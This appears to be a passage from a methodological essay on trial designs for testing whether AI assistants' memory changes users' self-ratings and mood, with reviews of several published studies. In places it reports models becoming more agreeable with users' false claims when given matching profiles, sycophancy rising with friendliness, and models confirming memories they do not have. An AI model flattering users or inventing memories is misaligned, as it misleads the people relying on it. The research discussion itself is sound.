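In a parallel-group trial, each user stays in one condition throughout. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used this design with 992 people over five days. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used it with about 2,000 British adults over four weeks. A six-month trial of this kind would compare six months with memory against six months without, which is the comparison required by the definition of drift. The drawback is that people rate themselves very differently to begin with, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

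A crossover trial avoids that problem by giving each user both conditions in turn and comparing users with themselves. *Not Forgotten* (2026) used this design for a humanoid robot head called Kim. Participants saw two versions in random order, one that recalled personal details, such as a favourite dish, and one that didn't. The design is sensible for studying how a robot comes across, but it works much less well for self-descriptions because of carryover, an effect of memory that persists after memory is switched off.

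Suppose memory raises a user's rating by τ while it is on, and *c* of that increase remains in the period after it goes off. Ratings may also change by *p* from the first period to the second for unrelated reasons. For each user, the researchers subtract the rating without memory from the rating with it:

- Memory first: τ − *c* − *p*
- Memory second: τ + *p*
- Average of the two orders: τ − *c*/2

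Random order removes *p* but leaves half of the carryover in the estimate. If memory raises ratings by 0.2 points and the whole increase persists, the trial's estimate will be 0.1. The error is greatest when users have permanently adopted the assistant's view of them, which is the case that matters most here. Carryover can also make the estimate too large, because users who miss the feature may rate themselves lower than they would have if they had never had it.

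Drug trials deal with carryover by leaving a gap between the periods long enough for the first drug to leave the body. Switching memory off immediately removes the stored text from the assistant's input, but the user has already read the replies, and nobody knows how long a phrase like "you tend to be hard on yourself" stays with a person. Researchers could estimate *c* by adding each user's two ratings and comparing the totals between the two orders. But that compares different people, so it loses the precision that was the reason for choosing a crossover. Using only the first period avoids carryover but turns the study into a parallel-group trial of half the length.

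A withdrawal trial takes people who have used memory for a long time and switches it off for a random half. This is the quickest way to study people with a year of stored history, because they have already accumulated it. In the same notation, those who keep memory have an effect of τ and those who lose it have a remaining effect of *c*, so the trial estimates τ − *c*, the part of the drift that goes away when memory is switched off. A result of zero could mean that memory never changed how these users describe themselves, or that it changed them permanently. Losing a familiar feature also annoys people, and ratings collected in the first week may mostly reflect that annoyance.

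Researchers can also randomly switch memory on or off before every conversation. A user who has a hundred conversations then provides about fifty with memory and fifty without, which is a precise test of whether an afternoon's reminders affect that evening's answers. This design can't detect slow drift. If three months of reminders have lowered the runner's rating from 6 to 5, she says 5 whether memory is on or off that day, and the comparison shows no difference. An assistant that has a record of her knee on Monday but not on Tuesday would also seem broken. Session-by-session randomization is therefore best used inside the memory group of a parallel trial, to find which reminders have an immediate effect.

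### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

Outside researchers can't set the memory switch in someone's ChatGPT account, and a company may be unwilling to take the choice away from customers. Online platforms have the same problem with premium memberships, which they can promote to random users but can't impose on them (*Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments*, 2023). In a randomized encouragement design, researchers randomize the promotion and let everyone choose whether to join. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) traces the term to a 1988 paper by Holland.

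Suppose a random half of participants get a message explaining the benefits of memory and how to turn it on. Three months later, 70% of them have memory on, compared with 30% of the others, a difference of 40 percentage points. Those who got the message also rate their progress 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher on average, where the SD measures how widely ratings vary between people. That 0.06 SD difference is the intention-to-treat effect of the message.

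To get from the message to memory, imagine three kinds of user. About 30% would have memory on whether or not they got the message, another 30% would leave it off either way, and the remaining 40% turn it on only if they get the message. The message changes nothing for the first 60%, so the 40% must account for the whole difference:

0.06 = 0.40 × effect of memory, so effect of memory = 0.06 ÷ 0.40 = 0.15 SD.

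This calculation requires random assignment of the message, a clear difference in how many people use memory, and two further assumptions. One is that the message affects self-reports only by changing who uses memory. An invitation to let the assistant get to know them might make people reflect on their lives even if they never change the setting. If the message itself adds 0.02 SD, memory accounts for only 0.04 SD, and the answer should have been 0.10 SD. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any such direct effect by 2.5. Researchers can reduce this error by sending the other half an equally friendly message about an unrelated feature. But people who already had memory on may still respond to the first message by tidying up their stored entries, which changes what memory does without changing whether they use it.

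The other assumption is that the message doesn't lead anyone to do the opposite of what it encourages. It fails if, for example, the message reminds a privacy-minded user that memory is on and she turns it off. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that the assumption holds automatically if people in the comparison group have no access to the treatment. That might be true while a company is still rolling out a feature, but not when the feature is on by default and the message would probably have to encourage people to switch it off.

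Even if both assumptions hold, the 0.15 SD describes only the 40% whose use the message changed. No one can identify these people, because an encouraged user with memory on may be one of them or may be someone who would have had it on anyway. Hernán and colleagues argue that effects in such hidden groups are of no direct use to decision-makers. That seems too strict here, because a company that changes its default setting will mostly affect people who accept whatever they are offered, and they may resemble those who respond to a message. But the two groups may still differ, and dividing by 0.4 makes the estimate 2.5 times less precise as well as 2.5 times larger.

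### If some users go up and others go down

All of these designs estimate an average, and memory could have large effects that average to nothing. If memory systems hand users' own opinions back to them, as the tests by Bensal and colleagues suggest, self-critical users may become more critical and contented ones more contented. Suppose memory lowers the ratings of half the users by 0.3 SD and raises those of the other half by 0.3 SD. The mean effect is

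0.5 × (+0.3) + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0,

and the trial reports that memory makes no difference, although it has changed every single participant's answer.

The ratings in the memory group would be only slightly more spread out. If the shifts are unrelated to how users would otherwise have rated themselves, the standard deviation grows from 1 to √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.04, which is easy to miss. Splitting the results by age or sex helps only if the direction of the shift differs between those groups. Before the trial starts, the researchers need a reason to expect some users' ratings to rise and others' to fall.

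The memory store could be used to predict whether each user's self-rating will rise or fall, though this is a proposal and not an established method. Everyone would begin with a run-in period of perhaps six weeks, in which the software builds a memory store for each user but doesn't supply it to the assistant (withheld memory). At the end of the run-in, readers who haven't seen a user's self-ratings would use the store to rate the user on the same scale from 0 to 10. If the guitarist rates his progress a 6 and the readers give him a 4, his rating is predicted to fall. If they give him an 8, it is predicted to rise. The researchers would randomize only after making these predictions, supplying the store to the assistant for half of each predicted group and continuing to withhold it for the rest.

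Researchers can now estimate the effect of memory separately for users predicted to go up and users predicted to go down. If every prediction is correct, the estimates in the example are +0.3 and −0.3 SD. If 80% are correct, they shrink to 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18 SD in each direction. If the predictions are no better than guesses, both estimates are zero. A null result could therefore mean that memory has no effect or that the readers predicted badly. Some users may also resist an unflattering description, which would move their ratings opposite to the prediction.

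Scoring the store at the end of the trial, when it contains more, can mislead researchers because memory has by then affected what is in it. Suppose memory changes nobody's ratings. In both groups, half the users have improved and rate themselves 7, and half have got worse and rate themselves 3. Users without memory seldom tell the assistant how things turned out, so the tone of their stores is unrelated to their progress, and those with favourable and unfavourable stores both average 5. In the memory group, the assistant asks how the practice is going and users answer, so the stores become favourable for those who improved, who average 7, and unfavourable for those who got worse, who average 3. Comparing users with favourable stores across the two groups then suggests that memory raised ratings by 2 points, and comparing users with unfavourable stores suggests that it lowered them by 2.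 This is the pattern the researchers were looking for, even though memory changed nobody's ratings. Hernán and colleagues give the general rule, which is to study populations that can be defined by what is observable when the intervention begins.

The run-in has drawbacks. Participants have to agree to let software store information about them that they won't benefit from for six weeks. The researchers need control over the software, which for now probably means building their own chatbot or working with a company. By the sixth month, the assistant will also be drawing mostly on entries newer than those from the run-in, so the prediction may no longer hold.

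### What should the other group get?

So far, the comparison group has had an assistant with no memory. Other comparison groups can isolate one ingredient of memory at a time.

| Assistant in the comparison group | What the difference from ordinary memory isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Everything that comes with memory | Can't show which ingredient matters |
| Facts without evaluations ("ran four times in May", never "is struggling") | Judgements in the store | A choice of facts can imply a judgement |
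| Balanced recall (a success alongside each setback) | One-sided selection | Misrepresents a person whose record really is one-sided |
| Mismatched profile (details of someone else) | The fact that the content is the user's own | The assistant tells users false things about themselves |

Fact and evaluation are hard to separate. Akbulut and colleagues told the model that wrote their summaries to be factual and neutral, so the memory in their trial was already close to the version without evaluations. But a neutral summary can still list five missed sessions and leave out the twenty that went ahead. Balanced recall, which mentions one success for each failure, addresses that problem but would overstate the successes of a man who practised twice in a month and skipped ten times. It might be better to mention successes and failures in proportion to how often they occurred, though this requires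 a record from outside the chats.

Researchers have so far used mismatched profiles only to test models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, each containing a claim that the model might wrongly endorse. They put a one-paragraph user profile before each message and counted how often the model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. A profile that matched the invented user raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference.

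So the extra agreement came from information that fitted the user, not merely from having a profile in the input. Length didn't explain it either, since a long run of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points. But Jain and colleagues had found that unrelated chats made two models more agreeable, so a control for length is still worth including. However, long conversations with an invented user raised the rate somewhat even when a different user had written the message, so personal conversation in general seems to make models a little more agreeable.

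A mismatched profile is harder to use with real people. A runner whose assistant asks about a knee injury she never had will notice at once, and from then on the study measures her reaction to a faulty product. If the researchers remove every detail she could check, they are left with a vague description that most people would recognize themselves in, and it might change her self-description as effectively as a true one. That would be an interesting finding, but the researchers would have to deceive participants for months. Deceiving them for a single session and explaining fully afterwards is easier to defend.

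### Differences that come along with memory

Users notice when an assistant has memory, and noticing may affect them apart from anything the assistant recalls. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations. The average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. A partial remedy is to give both groups visible memory but limit it in one group to harmless things such as the user's name and preferred language, so that both groups know the assistant remembers them. But this comparison no longer measures the effect of having any memory at all, and users with the fuller version will still notice more. Asking users which group they think they are in is a useful but rough check, because they judge partly by tone. The same trial also varied how friendly the models were, and even people whose assistant had no memory rated the friendlier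 ones 13.2 points more personalized.

The two groups' assistants often follow different instructions as well. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the memory group's model had a long set of rules for personalizing its replies from the first day, when it had nothing yet to remember. The team estimates that these users were already less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice at the first session (by 0.35 SD), though the estimate comes from a straight line fitted to all five sessions. The team acknowledges that the instructions may explain the gap. Their other suggestion, that people may resist a model that appears to know them too soon, can't easily explain a gap on a day when the model had no memories of them. The published instructions for personalized models also include a line about matching the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the published control instructions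 lack. Such a line could plausibly affect how people talk about their mood.

The obvious remedy is to give both groups identical instructions and leave the memory space empty for one. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) shows how much matching the instructions can matter. It tested a prompt that guides AI companions in using memories against a control that removed only the parts about memory and kept the general advice on conversation. Two judge models preferred the full prompt's replies only slightly more often (55 wins to 46 and 70 to 58, with the rest ties), so the memory rules may have contributed little. However, a model told to use memories it doesn't have may make some up. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, has a category for models that confirm memories missing from their store.

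The effect of better answers is harder to separate from the effect of memory, because memory is meant to improve answers. Researchers can at least measure the improvement by asking the assistant the same questions with and without a user's store and having people rate the replies blind. Kirk and colleagues similarly checked whether their models' abilities changed with friendliness, using 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. Most scores barely changed within the range used in the trial, but sycophancy rose steadily with friendliness, so a quality check has to cover agreeableness as well as correctness. A trial could also add a group whose assistant uses the store to choose its advice but never mentions the past. If self-descriptions shift only when the assistant also mentions the past, better advice is probably not the cause. But the comparison is imperfect, because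 the runner can infer from a plan that spares her knee that the assistant remembers it, even if the reply doesn't say so.

Conversation time is easier to control. Akbulut and colleagues kept daily conversations to 15 to 20 minutes, and Kirk and colleagues kept weekday conversations to 5 to 10 minutes. If memory normally keeps people talking for longer, fixing the length removes part of its effect, and the company can no longer use the result to answer its question about the default setting. Conversations of equal length can also differ in content. In the five-day trial, the number of personal details users revealed per session grew somewhat faster with memory than without it.

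Users with memory switched off can still give the assistant their history. Some will paste in notes about their injuries, and others will keep one chat open for months, which gives the assistant much of what a memory store would. Researchers can close each chat after a day and search the logs for repeated background information, but closing chats makes the study less like ordinary use and doesn't stop people from explaining themselves again. Those who do should stay in the analysis, since they may be the users who care most about being understood. Researchers should report how much history the comparison group re-entered, because re-entry will usually make the effect of memory look smaller than it is.

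Many participants will also have another assistant on their phone with its memory switched on. Akbulut and colleagues asked about outside use and found that their results remained after they adjusted for it. This adjustment is riskier in a trial lasting months, because being assigned an assistant without memory may lead people to use another one, and adjusting for something the assignment has changed can introduce bias. Researchers can ask about other assistants before randomizing and balance the groups on the answers, and they can pay participants to turn memory off elsewhere. They could also recruit only people who use no other assistant, but such people are increasingly rare, and memory may affect their self-descriptions differently from other people's.

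## What can the OpenAI–MIT studies and other long studies show about memory?

The trials by Akbulut and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, which both varied an assistant's memory, lasted five days and four weeks. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for as long or much longer, but without varying memory. The best-known such work is from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with paid participants and a separate analysis of how ordinary users used ChatGPT. Neither study can isolate an effect of memory, though the trial could have done so by also varying memory.

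### Everyone in the trial had memory

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Each got a new ChatGPT account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT by text, by voice with a reserved and professional personality, or by voice with a more engaging one. Within each of these groups, some participants got a personal topic each day ("Help me reflect on my most treasured memory"), some got a practical one such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

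The trial had four main outcomes, all self-reported.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of study |
| Socializing with other people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of study |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

In the first version of the trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported small differences between conditions after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of the conditions. A trial this size could still have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each of the text and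 voice groups, a plain comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for starting scores would make it somewhat more sensitive.

Phang and colleagues report that memory was on in all the trial accounts, for both text and voice. Custom instructions, a setting in which users tell ChatGPT about themselves and how they want it to reply, were also on. The trial therefore has no comparison group without memory from which to estimate drift.

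The memory feature was also early and limited. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that, starting April 10, 2025, ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. The first version of the trial paper came out about two weeks before that, so participants would have had only the older saved notes. Their accounts were new, so the memory store started empty, and a participant who did the minimum talked to ChatGPT for 140 minutes in total.

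Different kinds of conversation probably left different material in the assistant's memory. Someone who spent a month talking about treasured memories must have given the assistant more to recall about her feelings than someone who spent it on budgeting. But the conversations differed just as much, so even a large gap between these two groups would have been weak evidence about the effect of memory.

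On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialized less with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, illustrates how including a group without a chatbot can change the conclusion. In it, 296 first-year students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

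### Why time spent can't be read as a cause

The clearest pattern in the OpenAI–MIT trial was that people who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less, and reported more dependence and problematic use, whichever experimental condition they were in. Most participants did little more than the minimum, but a small group used ChatGPT far more.

The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants chose how many minutes they spent with the chatbot, so this result doesn't have the authority of a randomized trial. A lonely person has more reason to keep talking to a chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone whose relationship ended in week two and who then became lonelier and used ChatGPT more.

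The same problem would affect a memory trial that compared people with equal usage. Suppose memory has no effect on loneliness but encourages people to chat for longer. Each group has 100 people, of whom 50 score 3 on the loneliness scale and 50 score 2. Without memory, only the lonelier half have long conversations. With memory, 25 of the less lonely people do too.

| Mean loneliness | Without memory | With memory |
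|---|---|---|
| People with long conversations | 3.00 (50 people) | 2.67 (75 people) |
| People with short conversations | 2.00 (50 people) | 2.00 (25 people) |
| Everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Among people who talk for a long time, memory appears to reduce loneliness by a third of a point, but only because it led people who were already less lonely to join that row. The bottom row gives the right answer because it keeps everyone in the group they started in.

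This worry is plausible for the OpenAI–MIT trial. Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. That could be chance, but it is also consistent with the assigned condition influencing how long people talked.

### What three months of ordinary use recorded

For the platform study, Phang and colleagues used an LLM to look for emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading them. The LLM answered narrow questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or the assistant had used a pet name. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT and hear it reply. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

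The mid-November 2024 survey of both groups drew 4,076 responses. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though few people in either group did. Most of the questions were about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so the answers can't show how users rated their own progress or mood. The survey was also an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Because the voice feature was at first available only in the mobile app, many of the people the researchers wanted to hear from may never have seen the pop-up.

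The long part of the study followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months. For users with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each kind of emotional content. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a small number rose. Part of the decline may come from how users were selected, because someone who qualifies on an exceptionally heavy day is likely to have calmer days afterwards, whatever ChatGPT does.

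These three months produced no repeated self-reports. The closest measure is a classifier that looked for expressions of self-doubt or self-worth in conversations, but memory could change what it finds without changing how users see themselves. If the assistant asks how last week's interview went, the user will probably talk about it, and may voice a self-criticism that she already held but would otherwise have kept to herself.

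ChatGPT's memory worked in voice mode, but the study compared heavy users with a random sample and did not compare people who had memory on with people who did not. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the information to tell whether rising emotional content came from the model or from events in users' lives. So even a steep rise over three months would not have shown what effect memory had.

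### What a memory trial could copy

The most useful part of the trial to copy is its account setup. OpenAI configured each participant's account in advance to match their assigned condition, so a company that cooperated in the same way could randomize memory and keep everything else the same.

The questionnaires would mostly work in a memory trial too. Participants reported how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after each daily session, answered longer questions every week, and completed the main scales at the end. With eight loneliness items, researchers could also check whether the items still relate to one another as they did at the start, as Oort's method requires. But participants always answered the daily mood questions straight after a conversation with ChatGPT, so their answers don't measure how they felt during the rest of the day. The researchers first measured dependence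 and problematic use after a week of exposure, presumably because they thought people couldn't rate their dependence on an assistant they had barely used. In a memory trial, a starting score taken that late would already include a week of any drift, so researchers should collect ratings of progress, mood and identity before the first conversation.

Researchers could use logged conversations to check whether the assistant had brought up a user's past. The trial produced over 300,000 messages, and a classifier could mark every reply that refers to an earlier conversation. Phang and colleagues' classifier marks a whole conversation if any single message qualifies, so longer conversations are more likely to be marked, and memory may make conversations longer. Counting by message, as Fang and colleagues did, mostly avoids this problem.

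The team also ran a pilot with about 100 people, then preregistered its questions by publishing them before the main study. A study of self-descriptions needs this because researchers have so many results to choose from. If they test four outcomes in each of three kinds of user, the tests are independent, and memory has no effect, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Preregistration doesn't lower that chance, but it lets readers see which of the twelve tests the researchers had promised to rely on.

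### A year with Character.AI

Few studies of chatbot users last a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, partners or mentors. It surveyed 439 of those users again an average of 12 months later.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (a difference of one standard deviation at the start predicted a difference of 0.43 standard deviations at follow-up). They also disclosed more about themselves and used the chatbots more for companionship. Among the 331 people who kept using Character.AI, the number whose own description of the relationship included companionship rose from 173 to 217.

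This last result shows that a study can ask people for a description in their own words a year apart and find a change, but it is harder to know what changed. The users may have grown closer to their chatbots, or they may have become more comfortable using the word "companion" for software. The figures exclude the 108 people who answered the second survey but had stopped using Character.AI, and who seem less likely to have moved toward that word.

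The team tested whether early use predicted later use, and whether later use was associated with lower well-being. After adjusting for later use and initial well-being, early use had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The indirect association through later use was significant but tiny, with one SD more interaction at the start corresponding to well-being 0.03 SD lower. The team then found that people who used chatbots more also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for most of the link with well-being.

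However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone whose friends moved away in month eight might have less company, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more as a result. The data would look the same if heavier chatbot use had come first. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier doesn't show the order of events within that year. A third survey halfway through would help, as would asking people when each change happened.

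Only 37% of the original group answered the second survey. The people whose later use the researchers could observe may differ from the others in ways that no question captured. Zhang and colleagues' models of later use correct for this by estimating the correlation between unmeasured reasons for being observed and unmeasured reasons for heavier use. The correlations were between 0.29 and 0.37, so the people observed tended to be more engaged than their first answers would suggest. The correction matters, but it depends on assumptions about the people who did not answer, and researchers would need the missing answers to check them.

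The survey also changed one of its questions. At first, people picked one main reason for using chatbots from a list of four, while a year later they rated each reason separately. The new format was sensible because people often have several reasons, but researchers can't measure change by comparing the two sets of answers. A study of drift should keep the old question, even if it is flawed, and add the better one beside it.

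All this makes the study a poor guide to memory in particular. Zhang and colleagues include chatbots that recall earlier conversations in the background to their argument, but they compared people by how much and how they used Character.AI, not by whether it recalled earlier conversations with them.

### Replika against word games

A randomized study can account for differences between people who choose to chat and people who don't, yet still not compare chatbots with and without memory. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Participants answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, including a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health, with items such as "I feel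 I belong in my community".

Overall, chatting with Replika made no significant difference to social health or relationships compared with playing word games. This comparison is more informative than a before-and-after one because both groups had a daily task, earned money and answered the same questions repeatedly, which rules these out as explanations for any difference between the groups. But word games differ from a companion in nearly every respect, so a difference could have come from the conversation, the friendliness or anything Replika remembered.

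The researchers also asked participants how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Participants answered on a scale where 4 was neutral, and the researchers calculated the size of the impact as |*x* − 4|, which keeps opposite effects from cancelling. Answers of 2 and 6 both score 2, although one reports harm and the other benefit.

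But it relies on people knowing what the chatbot did to them. To answer correctly, a participant would have to compare her relationships with how they would have been if she had spent the three weeks on something else. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact. Their statistical model is consistent with the desire for connection leading people to see Replika as more humanlike, and that perception leading them to report a larger impact. However, the study didn't randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, and people who see a chatbot as humanlike may just be more willing to credit it with an effect.

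### Feeling remembered and being remembered

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to study memory by asking users whether the assistant remembers them and comparing their answers with how they describe themselves. Researchers without access to accounts might try this method because it is easier.

The 24 participants, all university students, had ten daily conversations of about five minutes each with a voice agent called InteLLA. InteLLA retrieved pieces of earlier conversations during each new one, and it opened every session after the first by referring to something the student had said before. After each session, students rated how familiar the agent felt, how comfortable they were telling it things, how well it remembered, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it.

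The researchers then tested whether one rating predicted another in the next session. For familiarity and perceived memory, their model is in essence

memoryₜ₊₁ = personal level + β · familiarityₜ + ρ · memoryₜ + γ · session + error,

where *t* counts sessions. The personal level removes stable differences between students, such as one who gives everything high marks. The ρ term takes account of how well the student thought the agent remembered last time, and the γ term of any steady trend over the ten days. A positive β therefore means that after a session in which the agent felt unusually familiar, a student rated its memory higher the next time than her previous memory rating would predict.

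Perceived memory followed from earlier familiarity, enjoyment and self-disclosure. Students who felt better remembered in one session were more comfortable disclosing things in the next, and that comfort went with enjoying the session more. Everyone had the same memory system throughout, so differences in whether the agent had memory can't explain these results.

Some of the link may still reflect what the agent recalled. A student who talks openly on Tuesday gives InteLLA more to bring up on Wednesday, so a higher memory rating could be accurate. That explanation works less well for enjoyment, since a conversation can be funny without containing much to recall. The questionnaire may also contribute to the link. "Perceived memory" averaged two items, whether the agent remembers past conversations and whether it understands the user, and people readily feel understood by someone they like.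 With 24 students and twenty possible links between ratings, the individual estimates are also uncertain.

Relying on perceived memory could mislead a study of self-descriptions. A runner who has had a good month may enjoy her chats more, feel that the assistant remembers her, and rate her progress highly. A survey would then show that people who feel remembered are more positive about themselves, even though the assistant's stored memory had no effect. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, even people whose assistant had no memory gave it some credit for remembering. Perceived memory is worth measuring as an outcome, or to check whether participants noticed which kind of assistant they had been given, but researchers need the memory setting and the logs to establish what the assistant could recall.

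### Comparing people who chose their own setting

Suppose, then, that a company has the true setting for every account, and surveys users with memory on and off. This removes the error in people's impressions but not the reasons they had for choosing. Prior distress is the obvious one. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 200 are going through a bad time and rate their mood 4 out of 10, while the other 800 rate theirs 7. Memory affects nobody's mood. Of the 200, 160 keep memory on because they are tired of explaining their situation, and so do 400 of the rest. The average mood is

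- with memory: (160 × 4 + 400 × 7) ÷ 560 = 6.1
- without memory: (40 × 4 + 400 × 7) ÷ 440 = 6.7

Memory appears to lower mood by 0.6 points. If the researchers knew which users were distressed before memory was available, they could compare users with similar levels of distress, and the gap would disappear. But if they measure distress after a year of memory, the assistant may have influenced users' answers, and adjusting for them could remove part of a real effect.

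Reverse causation could push the result the other way. If self-critical users are the most likely to turn memory off, a later survey will make memory seem to protect people from thinking badly of themselves. Dates can rule out the setting as the cause when a user's ratings fell before the setting changed. They can't show that the setting caused a later fall, because the user may have turned memory off after feeling things getting worse.

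People who turn memory off for privacy reasons may also be less willing to tell a survey that they feel low, which would raise their ratings without their mood being any better. Adjusting for earlier ratings would not fully solve this, because those ratings would be inflated too, and a person may be more guarded in some months than in others.

Heavier use is the hardest confound to deal with because it may be both a cause and a result of having memory. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day has more reason to keep memory on, more stored memories and more exposure to everything else about the assistant. Researchers can safely adjust for use from before memory was available, but not for later use, for the reason shown in the example about long conversations.

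These influences can also hide an effect. Phang and colleagues compared heavy voice users who had set custom instructions with those who hadn't, and found no meaningful difference in how often their conversations had emotional content. Custom instructions, like memory, give the assistant information about the user. But people who write them may be more practical than average, which would lower the emotional content, and the instructions might raise it by the same amount, leaving no visible difference between the groups.

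When a company introduces a feature, some of the choice disappears. According to Willison, in May 2025 only paying customers had the version of memory that drew on past chats, while free users had only saved notes. Paying and free users differ in many ways, so comparing their ratings that month would be a mistake, but researchers could compare how much each group's ratings changed:

effect = (paying, after − paying, before) − (free, after − free, before).

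If paying users' average rating of their progress rose from 6.0 to 6.3 over the spring and free users' rose from 5.5 to 5.7, the estimated effect of the new feature would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 points. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between the groups. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the new feature, which would be false if paying users also got a better model that spring and it affected their ratings. It also requires ratings from before the launch, and researchers must keep users who upgrade partway through in their original group.

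## Can repeated momentary reports separate felt mood from remembered mood?

Suppose a randomized trial finds that, after six months, users whose assistant has memory rate their mood over the past week lower than users whose assistant doesn't. The assistant's memory caused the difference, but the ratings alone don't show whether these users felt worse during the week or felt the same as the other users and remembered the week as worse. The second could happen if, for example, the assistant brought up two bad afternoons and none of the good ones.

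Researchers can try to separate felt mood from remembered mood with ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questions about the present moment several times a day or week. Reporting a current feeling requires very little memory, so researchers can compare a person's answers over a week with what she later says about that week.

### How a week of prompts works

People usually get the questions on a phone. Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, tested several versions of the method with 411 American adults over 28 days. Under the fixed schedule with four prompts a day, the app prompted people 30, 300 and 570 minutes after waking and an hour before bed. Under the random schedule, it divided each person's waking hours into quarters and prompted them at a random time in each.

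Random prompt times suit a study of an assistant better than fixed ones. Suppose a teacher always talks to her assistant at nine in the evening, and one of her four fixed daily prompts arrives at half past. A quarter of her reports will then follow a chat, although chats take up far less than a quarter of her day. Random prompts would reach her after a chat only as often as she is in that situation.

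The app also needs a limit on how late people can answer. If they had all afternoon, they could wait until they felt calm enough to answer, and their answers would describe that calmer moment. In Businelle and colleagues' study, the phone rang and vibrated for 30 seconds at a time, and if someone kept ignoring it, the app prompted them again 15 minutes later, up to twice.

The items should ask how people feel at that moment. The German questionnaire examined in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* has 11 statements, including "I feel cheerful", "I feel lonely" and "I cannot stop overthinking things". Someone could easily answer the last one from a general belief about herself. If an assistant had called her an overthinker, her answer to that item would be more open to its influence than her answers to the other two.

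Four prompts a day for six months would total about 730, which few people would tolerate. Researchers can instead measure in short bursts, such as one week at the start, one after three months and one after six, totaling 84 prompts. At the end of each week, participants rate their average mood over those seven days on the same scale. Unlike a then-test, this rating covers a period for which momentary reports exist.

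One week of prompts gives only a rough estimate of one person's average mood. If the teacher answers 21 of 28 prompts and her mood varies with a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, her weekly average is uncertain by about 20 ÷ √21 = 4.4 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because moods a few hours apart tend to be similar. Averages over hundreds of users are much more precise.

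### People misremember even yesterday

In *Memories of yesterday's emotions* (2009), Miron-Shatz, Stone and Kahneman asked 810 women in one study and 615 in another to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their emotions both in each episode and for the day as a whole. The women gave higher ratings to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions for the whole day than for the episodes, and the difference was larger for unpleasant emotions.

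The women reconstructed the episodes a day later, so the study compares detailed recollections with general ones rather than with feelings reported at the time. It still gives a good reason not to measure mood on a single scale from bad to good. If an assistant's reminders make both the good and the bad parts of a week seem stronger, the two effects could cancel out on such a scale, whereas separate ratings for "cheerful" and "sad" would show both.

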